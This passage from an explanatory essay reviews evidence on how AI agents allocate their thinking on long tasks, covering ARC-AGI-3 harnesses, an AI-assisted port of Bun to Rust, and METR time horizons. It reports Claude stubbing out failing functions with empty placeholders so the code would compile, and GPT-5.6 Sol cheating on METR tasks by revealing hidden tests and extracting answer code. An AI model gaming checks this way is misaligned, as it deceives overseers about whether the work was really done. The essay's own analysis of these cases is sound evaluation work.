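where Q is the predicted gain in final quality from thinking longer and G is the predicted saving in total processing. O and H measure how scarce the remaining budget is, λ sets the weight of the saving, and p₁ and p₂ are prices that the controller learns. If U is zero or more, the agent gets the long allowance. This is close to Russell and Wefald's value of computation, with the cost of a thought depending on what else the agent might need the tokens for.

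The controller has fewer than 5,000 adjustable parameters, and the language model paired with it does not change. The table compares the percentage of tasks the same agent completed under three policies.

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory, key–value store (155 questions) | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, vector store (155) | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, running summary (155) | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
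| Programming (126 problems) | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Customer service (40 conversations) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics (500 problems) | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise that PORA beat the best outside method by 17.4 to 32.9 percentage points on the memory tasks, but most of that lead had little to do with choosing when to think. On the key–value task, their agent scored 74.2% even when it always thought briefly, while the best outside method scored 44.5%. The fairer comparison is with always thinking at length. PORA's largest gain over that approach was 6.5 points, or ten questions, and it lost by four questions on the running-summary task.

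The evidence that PORA saves tokens is more convincing. On the programming problems, it solved one more than the agent that always thought at length, with about half the tokens. When the researchers trained the controller on the same data but shuffled the measured differences among states, it solved 83 of the 126 problems instead of 93, so the original controller had learned something about when to think. On the vector-store task, halving the learned prices lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%.

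The application and memory controllers each learned from at most two dozen pairs of runs, so the estimates are noisy. Each kind of task also needs its own controller, and the controllers' advantage over fixed allowances was smaller with other language models.

### When the task changes during the work

In these experiments, the task stays the same while the agent works on it. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) considers what to do when information is still arriving and may later change. It is a position paper with a research agenda, and its numbers come from an invented example.

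In the example, a system has to answer a question about a text that arrives in four parts between 0 and 3 seconds. The input ends at 4 seconds and the answer is due at 4.5. If the question comes first, the system can count what it needs as each part arrives and answer at 4.25. If the question comes at the end, the same counting would make the answer late, at 5.25. The system has two ways to prepare:

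- It can index the whole text, which takes 3.25 seconds of computation and lets it answer any question at 4.25.
- It can guess the question. If the guess is right, it uses 1.75 seconds of computation and answers at 4.5. If the guess is wrong, it uses 2.75 seconds and answers too late.

With 3.5 seconds of computation available, the index is better, because it always works and a guess is right only 60% of the time. With 2.75 seconds, the system doesn't have enough time for the index, so guessing is better. The value of a thought therefore depends partly on when the system will learn what the thought is for.

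Zhang also discusses what happens when an agent has relied on information that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the agent arranging the house move has noted that both leases change over on the 30th, and so decided against renting storage. If the new landlord moves the date to the 5th, the agent needs to correct its notes and also reconsider storage, because that decision depended on the date. If it recorded the reason for each decision, it can find the ones to reconsider. But if its summary contains only "no storage needed", it may have to rebuild its conclusions from the original evidence. Zhang proposes testing when such rebuilding is worth the effort, but has not yet run the experiments.

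### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of managing thought over many steps, because the player gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal by experimenting. The games are unfamiliar, turn-based and played on a grid. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games.

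In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

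| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At high effort, the harness made a 45-point difference. The runs that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for those that scored 62.7%.

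TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a sceptical reading of the 99.9% score, attributing it to an assembled system rather than to the model OpenAI sells. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued the opposite about its previous model two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but these were also deleted, oldest first, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,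 and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so on this reading the lower score mainly reflects the handicap of losing it. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the explanation fits the pattern in Astra's scores. More effort generally helped a great deal in the Standard harness and made almost no difference in the adapter, as one would expect if a model that keeps its conclusions has less to work out at each step.

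The adapter preserves Astra's own thoughts, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it determines which rule Astra tests or when Astra stops exploring. The gap is therefore good evidence that memory matters, but weak evidence that the harness was managing the thinking. But deciding what to write down before forgetting everything else is also part of managing mental activity, and the Standard harness tests it more directly. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both scores.

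In its notes, Astra developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% in the same Standard harness, so most of the progress on that version of the test came from the model.

Other harnesses have produced similar jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% over 25 games, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The harness, based on *PRO-LONG*, started a new agent for each round of planning and gave it a log of the game to search. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 25 games appear to be the public ones and the model could run code (it wrote 734 scripts). But the external log seems to have helped in much the same way as preserved reasoning. ARC Prize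 cautions that all these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Porting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, was a much larger job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

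Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to translate the whole program at once rather than gradually, and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows did the rest, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Each workflow was a loop that handed out tasks. Typically, one copy wrote a change, two looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, because Sumner thinks whoever wrote the code is biased towards accepting it. The loop gave every change two reviews, whether it was trivial or difficult, whereas PORA's controller tries to predict where extra thought will help.

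For much of the project, other software produced the list of what to work on next, so nobody had to judge what was worth thinking about. Once the code existed, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among the 64 copies. Later, the failing tests served as the list, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. Every error had to be fixed eventually, so a poor choice of which to fix first did little harm. A house move has no equivalent tool to detect that nobody has checked when the lease ends.

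Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's files, so he had Claude add a rule to the loop forbidding the commands that caused this. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which met the instruction but defeated its purpose. Claude also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours.

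The finished version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults the old version didn't have), all since fixed. The result is impressive evidence of what a model, a harness and an expert can do together, but weaker evidence of how Claude would have managed alone, since Sumner chose the strategy and corrected the process. Anthropic reports that its developers migrated ten smaller code packages in a similar way within a month, so the method doesn't depend entirely on one engineer.

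### Does it matter where the control is?

There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the model or the harness manages the thinking. Russell and Subramanian judged a machine by its whole program, and a harness with a model inside it is one program. *Thinking Before Thinking* appeals to a related idea from philosophy, that notes and other outside aids can be part of someone's thinking rather than just a record of it. Most people would say that a person who relies on a calendar manages her time well, as long as she keeps her appointments. Someone who wants half a million lines of code translated has little reason to care which component decided what to work on.

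However, where the control sits affects how well it transfers to new tasks. A rule in a harness works in the situations its author foresaw. Sumner's loop had no rule against empty placeholders until he saw the problem, and a loop for porting code wouldn't help with arranging a house move. A model that had learned to notice when it was following an instruction but defeating its purpose could use that skill in both tasks. Learned control can also be narrow, as PORA's separate controllers show, so moving a decision from code into trained weights doesn't guarantee that it will transfer.

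The distinction also matters for judging Martin's 2020 forecast that better text prediction would not produce the ability to manage mental activity. A system that gets this ability from its engineers is not evidence against him, and it supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that people could build the missing parts around a predictor. The experiments in *Thinking Before Thinking* fall in between. People wrote the four stages, but models with no special training for them were good enough at judging which work was worth doing to improve their scores.

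The division of work between models and engineers is also changing. At Sumner's request, Claude wrote and edited the workflows that directed its own copies. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in the *PRO-LONG* harness, Astra built a set of tools for each game, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened. OpenAI now trains its models with the same setup of preserved reasoning and summaries that it uses in its products. As models take over more of the engineers' work, asking who notices when a rule has stopped working becomes more useful than asking which file contains it. In the Bun port, Sumner was usually the one who noticed.

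## How long are the tasks that AI systems finish, and what does that show?

Sumner estimated that the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, also measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. Its results are probably the best-known evidence that AI systems can handle long jobs. METR reports each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

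### How METR computes a time horizon

METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If two people finish a task in 2 hours and 8 hours, its length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. The people it hires know no more about the project than a new employee would, so they are slower than someone who already works on it.

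An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if b is 1, but 30 minutes if b is 0.5.

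The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR also does not count a job as long if it splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

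### From half a minute to half a day

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These estimates shift when METR changes its method. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about 3 hours after both changes. This difference is small compared with the 180-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in under three years.

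The most recent values are much less certain because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail them, and it needs enough failures to estimate the length at which a model fails half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and that its 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Mythos Preview the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR now labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

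The human timings add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these timings. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which this analysis could not check.

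Horizons are far shorter at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the model failed only because every step carried the same small risk, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon, which is 93 minutes. METR published both numbers before its March correction, so the ratio may be somewhat off, but GPT-5's results also suggest that equal risk per step doesn't explain the failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. Something about the tasks besides their length must therefore decide many of the failures.

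### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard simple harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three values for the model's time horizon because the result depends heavily on how it scores these runs.

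| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | |

The usual rule gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids this but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

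A model that cheats is also choosing what to think about. If its goal is a high score, it may be using its effort well when it searches for the hidden tests instead of the fault in the program. A low horizon under the usual rule could therefore mean that the model controls its thinking poorly, or that it controls its thinking well but pursues the wrong goal.

### METR's November update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relies on reporting by The Information and writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

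Doubling at that rate means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the January estimates, had calculated the same rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation and could no longer expand so fast. If Faisal's figure is right, that slowdown had not begun by November.

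METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation largely means deciding which question is worth asking, so the first result is more direct evidence of how well models manage mental activity than a time horizon is. But the models may also have failed because they knew too little about what METR needed.

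### How do agents do on real research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents, with an AI classifier judging which ones succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts supplying a missing password the same as warning the agent that its whole approach is wrong, though only the warning would mean that a person was managing the agent's thinking. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. They may be bad at it, or nobody may have asked them to do it, since people still set the research priorities.

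The agents have since needed less help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that between March and October their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

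In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

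An agent can have a horizon of 16 minutes and still succeed on 46% of tasks that take several hours, if success falls slowly with length. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and Naam used a different method, but it shows that his figure is plausible. An agent like this is useful for long tasks, but it fails often enough that someone needs to check its results even on fairly short ones.

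Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. This is harder to establish, because the success rate at a given task length also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. The rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability if researchers assign more difficult work as agents improve, and faster if they learn to assign only what agents do well.

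METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI, but staff told it that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. People can evidently work much faster with AI while still choosing the direction. Outsiders can't examine the case closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

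In a smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) let agents choose more of the direction of the work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they do show that an agent can carry out every technical step of a long project and still not produce research that experts accept.

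Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep making sensible small decisions over a long period. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can last for more than 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then follow an irrelevant line of thought and rarely recover. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones break down. But the failure is a clear example of bad management of mental activity, since the agents could do every step but kept thinking about the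 wrong thing.

### What else could lengthen the horizon?

A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how well a model chose what to think about. An eight-hour task may consist of seven hours of typing and one real decision. Or a person may spend six of those hours on a wrong guess about a fault, while a model that was trained on the same fault finds it immediately. At least four other improvements could therefore lengthen horizons even if models were no better at managing their thinking.

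One explanation is greater accuracy at each step, which lets a model complete longer runs even when it has no choices to make. Researchers could test this with pairs of tasks that have the same number of steps. In one task, a program would list what to fix next, as the compiler did in the Bun port, and in the other the agent would have to work that out. If newer models improve equally on both, accuracy explains the gain. If they improve more on the second, their control has probably improved too.

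METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to a mistake usually means dropping one line of thought for another, so it depends at least partly on how well a system controls its own reasoning.

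Models may also have become more familiar with the kinds of task METR uses. Developers train them heavily on programming problems that can be scored automatically, and a model that recognises a type of job may follow the usual order of work. To rule this out, researchers would need unfamiliar tasks that take people equally long. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. This counts against an explanation based on software alone, though developers may have trained for some of those areas too. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games give the player no instructions, is harder to attribute to familiarity.

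In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects that much of the recent advance came from harnesses, code interpreters and programs that verify results. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it before the main test, so its series does not hold the harness constant. Researchers could test Marcus's suspicion by running old and new models in the same harness, and old models in the newest one. If a new harness gives an old model most of the improvement, then most of the advance came from engineering the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness and the model both made a large difference.

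Finally, newer agents may finish longer tasks just because they use more tokens. METR checks that each model had a large enough token budget. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it means that wasted thought hardly lowers a model's time horizon. Researchers could compare models at the same total budget. They could also randomly reassign the amounts of thinking an agent chose among its steps. If success falls while the token total stays the same, the agent was choosing well when to think longer.

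METR has tried something close to the first comparison. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 would buy about 4% at the human rate. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

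METR had seen the same pattern before, with agents doing well on small budgets and falling behind people as budgets grow. One would expect this from a system that works quickly through the obvious ideas and then can't work out what to try next, but an agent that chose perfectly among its ideas would show the same pattern if it had too few good ones. The human contributors weren't efficient either, since they said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work.

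A model can also solve problems well but manage its effort poorly. In the shared-budget exams, models that could solve many of the problems separately still chose among them no better than chance.

### Has the trend refuted the verdict of 2020?

One argument that AI systems have learned to manage their own reasoning is that they now finish much longer tasks. On Naam's version of METR's chart, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Debugging a complicated program for a day requires repeatedly deciding what to examine next, whether the current idea is still worth pursuing, and when the work is finished. Greater accuracy and larger token budgets help, but an agent that made these decisions badly would use the extra tokens to go further in the wrong direction. Further training turned text predictors into these agents, as Kokotajlo had thought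 possible and Martin had doubted. On this view, the remaining faults are a matter of degree and are shrinking quickly. OpenAI's estimate of unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. It adds that many premises of such forecasts are hotly contested.

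Sceptics reply that the benchmark leaves out most of what makes long-range planning hard. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring reduces the need for value judgements, and few of the tasks require economical use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. Managing mental activity matters least under these conditions. Someone arranging a house move, by contrast, has to decide for herself what counts as a good result, has limited time, and can't undo giving notice on her flat.

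Marcus objects to the 50% standard and points out that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each week's work, it will get through four weeks in a row only one time in 16, unless something catches its failures. A week is also short compared with the long-term planning that Martin's verdict was about, which includes goals that people pursue for decades.

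Sceptics can also point out that people still supply much of the judgement. OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them credited the agent with key insights.

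Martin's "none at all" is very hard to defend as a description of these systems, because METR's longer tasks can't all be completed by following a known route. It is less clear whether deciding what to check next in a faulty program is the same skill as deciding which project is worth a year. If it is, AI systems should become able to choose projects as their horizons grow; otherwise, horizons could reach many months while people still choose the projects. The useless evaluations in METR's November update fit better with these being different skills, but they come from a single round of testing, which can't show how fast the models are improving at such work.
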